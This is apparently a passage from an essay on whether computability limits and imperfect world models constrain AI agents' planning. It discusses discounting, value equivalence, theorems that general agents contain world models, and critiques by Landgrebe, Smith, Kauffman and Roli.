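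Yet the agent can calculate the value to any accuracy by running P for N steps, where N is large enough that γᴺ is below the permitted error. If P is still running after N steps, the agent uses 0 as its estimate of the value. For γ = 0.99 and a permitted error of 0.001, the agent needs 688 steps.

Now suppose that the agent must give up 0.01 to press the button. The button is worth more than 0.01 only if P stops within 458 steps, so an agent with time to run P for 458 steps can make the right decision. If the agent gives up nothing by pressing, it can press without running P, because it cannot lose. The agent doesn't need to answer the undecidable question of whether the button's value is exactly 0 in either case.

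Without discounting, the button is worth 1 if P ever stops and 0 otherwise. An estimate accurate to within 1/3 would be enough to tell whether P stops, so no program can produce one for every P. If pressing the button reduces the reward by 0.5, an agent that presses when P never stops, or doesn't press when P does stop, ends up 0.5 worse off than if it had chosen correctly. No program makes the right choice for every P. A deadline would make the choice computable again. If the button gives the reward only when P stops within a million steps, the agent can run P for a million steps to find out whether to press.

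Research on planning shows the same contrast. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) concludes that maximising total undiscounted reward over an unlimited future is undecidable when the agent may not see the whole state. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that no program can even approximate the best policies in general when the aim is a high long-run average reward. If a machine starts giving a reward of 1 per step when P stops, the long-run average is 1 however late that happens, while the discounted value shrinks towards 0 the longer P runs. Omid Madani and colleagues showed in 1999 that, even with discounting, it is undecidable whether some policy's value reaches an exact threshold. A small margin removes that difficulty, as it does for ties.

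### Preferences about the whole future

Every computable function is continuous, including one that calculates how good a history is. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* points out that after some finite number of facts about the history, the rest can change the answer only slightly. In its example, an agent gets 10 units of utility for pushing a button, no matter when. However long the agent has waited, its record so far fits both a history worth 10 and a history worth nothing, so no program can compute this utility function. If utility were discounted over time, late pushes would be worth almost nothing and a program could compute the total.

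Non-computability can therefore affect an agent's decisions if the agent gives a fixed weight to events however far in the future they occur, or to differences between states however small they are. Someone who wants a nuclear waste store never to leak, and considers a leak in a billion years as bad as one tomorrow, has such a preference. The preference is defensible, since many philosophers hold that suffering matters equally whenever it occurs. But if there is a fixed minimum chance each year that the present decision will stop having any effect, this person still has a finite planning horizon.

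### Models that agree only where it counts

The simulation lemma requires a model to predict every next state well, but planning may use much less than that. Many planning methods give each state s a provisional value v(s) and improve it by a calculation called a Bellman update:

new v(s) = expected reward + γ × expected v(next state).

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) defines two models as value equivalent if they produce the same updates for a given set of policies and a given set of functions. An agent that uses only those policies and functions can then plan equally well with the simpler of the two.

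For example, suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. A model in which the action always leads to a state worth 5 predicts the wrong state every time, but it gives the same update if the immediate reward is the same.

By the same idea, a model can leave out some non-computable features of a world. Suppose a delivery robot passes a screen that displays the digits of Ω, and neither its rewards nor its movements depend on the screen. A model without the screen is value equivalent for every function that ignores the screen. The robot can plan perfectly with this model, although no program can predict what the screen will show.

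A value-equivalent model becomes harder to simplify as it has to handle more functions and policies. If one of the functions is 1 in a particular state and 0 everywhere else, the model must give the correct probability of reaching that state. If there is a function like this for every state, and the policies try every action, the model must get all the transition probabilities right.

Grimm and colleagues argue that the principle explains the success of programs such as MuZero, which Google DeepMind trained to play Go, chess and video games. MuZero's model predicts rewards, values and good moves, but does not have to reproduce the next board or screen. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), relaxes the condition so that a model only has to give policies their correct final values. Several models can then meet the condition even when it covers every policy, and planning with any of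 them leads to an optimal policy. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also accepts that a world model can leave out aspects of the environment.

### What a competent agent must know

An agent that may have to pursue many different goals cannot leave out as much. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that its behaviour must encode an approximate model of the world. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

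- The world has finitely many states, which the agent sees in full, and at least two actions.
- The probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, and never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent's choices are not random.
- For every goal with up to n successive sub-goals, the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

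A goal can also include alternatives. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

If p is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, anyone who can query the agent can estimate p with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07. Making it ten times smaller requires goals about a hundred times as long.

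The method is to offer the agent a choice of tasks. Suppose we want to know the probability that pulling a lever opens a gate. We give a robot a goal it can achieve either by turning left and then getting at most 30 openings in 100 pulls, or by turning right and then getting more than 30. A competent robot turns in the direction that requires the more likely outcome. We then vary the number 30 until the robot changes direction. The number at which it switches, divided by 100, is close to the probability.

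Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The theorem gave no useful guarantee because the agents failed completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals.

The theorem shows that someone could recover a model from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses that model to plan. It also allows the agent to be badly wrong, in relative terms, about rare transitions. It does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities.

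Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose at random and cannot see the whole state, provided that δ is below 1/2. The extended result holds even in a world where all states look the same. This is possible because he defines the goals in terms of the true states. The agent can move at random, and needs to know the relevant probability only to decide which of two outcomes to aim for. He notes that the result would fail if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, and might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

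These theorems are consistent with value equivalence, since a wide range of goals has much the same effect as a wide range of functions v. They also do not support step 4, because an agent that is competent at goals of limited length needs only approximate probabilities. But if a program met the condition in the theorem of Richens and colleagues for every n with the same δ below 1, we could use it to compute p to any accuracy. So if p is non-computable, no program can be that competent at goals of every length. These goals have no deadline, like the undiscounted halting button, so every digit of p can eventually matter.

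### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022) make a broader case against partial models in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that a machine as intelligent as a human would have to emulate the human nervous system, and that this requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behavior. They hold that no such model is possible for complex systems, even though these systems obey the laws of physics, and conclude that machines will never match even the general intelligence of crows.

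They reason similarly about the world in which a machine would act. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) quotes their claim that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine meant to replace humans at complex tasks in natural environments. They also write that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. These claims come close to step 4.

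Their more serious point is that a model an agent has learned from a complex system may fit all the data so far and still fail tomorrow. They describe such systems as non-ergodic, meaning that averages over past behaviour lose information about what the system will do, and as non-Markovian, meaning that the last few states are not enough to predict the next. The simulation lemma remains true, but the agent has no way to show that ε is small.

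Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith show only that present methods cannot model complex systems perfectly. They compare their result to the undecidability of the halting problem, but the proof of undecidability derives a contradiction from assuming that a solution exists, and they offer nothing similar. To rule out new kinds of mathematics, they rely partly on the opinions of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport adds that most researchers want a system whose behaviour falls within the range of human ability, not an emulation of a brain, so its internal workings may be quite different from a brain's.

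Landgrebe and Smith also argue that approximations must fail because they deviate exponentially from reality. Rapaport takes this to be about computing time, but it seems to be about errors growing, as they do in chaotic systems. On that reading, weather forecasts are a counterexample, since they are useful even though their errors grow exponentially.

They also claimed that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after their book appeared, and Rapaport suggests that it arguably does what they thought impossible, at least if we do not require it to understand what it says.

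### Possibilities that nobody can list

A model usually starts with a list of possible states, but the biologist Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli argue in *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021) that nobody can list in advance the possibilities that living things will create. A screwdriver can open a tin of paint, wedge a door or spear a fish, and its possible uses have no natural end or order. Organs also gain new uses through evolution, as when the lungs of early fish became swim bladders. An agent cannot assign probabilities to possibilities it cannot list, and ε is undefined without those probabilities.

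Kauffman and Roli's argument is a good objection to any agent with a fixed set of categories. If a model has no category for a new kind of event, more precise probabilities will not help. But the argument concerns useful descriptions of the world, and does not show that physical states are impossible to list. An agent can also make a good decision without knowing every use of a screwdriver. To open a tin, it only has to find one use that works. If it does not know the others, it may still miss opportunities or fail to foresee what others will do.

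They also think that a program cannot discover new uses as organisms do. This needs further argument, because a short program can generate endlessly many descriptions and test them one by one without storing a list of them all. Whether it would find the useful ones in time is a practical question, which the lack of a complete list does not settle. An agent can also prepare for the unexpected by using incomplete models, which make no prediction about some events.

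### Accuracy in unfamiliar conditions

Even when the possible states are known, the simulation lemma requires a bound on the model's error in every state that matters to the choice. An agent can measure this error only in conditions it has encountered, and its plans may lead it into others.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 is in a corridor that gives a reward of 0.8 per step, so staying there has a value of 8. Its model is correct about everything the agent has seen, but wrongly predicts that the room behind an unopened door gives a reward of 1 per step from the next step onwards, which would have a value of 9. The agent goes through the door, but the room gives no reward and has no way out, so the agent loses the 8 it would have got by staying. A planner searches for the highest predicted value, so it tends to find places where its model overestimates the value.

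The agent could protect itself by treating unfamiliar rooms as worthless. It would then stay in the corridor and lose only 1 if the model was right about the room. This caution makes sense when mistakes are permanent, but when they can be undone, it may be better to open the door, look inside and update the model.

Richens and colleagues similarly conclude from their theorem that an agent is not guaranteed to succeed at unfamiliar long tasks when nobody can feasibly learn how the world works in advance. The agent will need to learn while it acts, and can do so only as fast as the world responds. It may still succeed, but success in familiar conditions is weak evidence that it will succeed in unfamiliar ones.

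### Comparison with human decision-makers

People also act without exact models or error limits. Rapaport cites the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that thinking and computing work only because they leave things out, since an agent that attended to everything could not act. Human drivers cannot emulate the traffic around them, and they have accidents. Rapaport therefore proposes judging self-driving cars by whether they have fewer serious accidents in total than human drivers, even if some are of new kinds.

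This comparison does not prove that a program can do as well as a person. Landgrebe and Smith deny that the brain is a machine of any kind, and could reply that people have ways of coping with complex systems that no program has. But they would need separate evidence about how brains work to support that claim.

Drivers in fog usually notice that they can see less, and slow down to give themselves more time to correct mistakes. A program can do the same, but only if it can detect that conditions have become unfamiliar, and a learned model may give confident predictions about situations unlike any in its training data.
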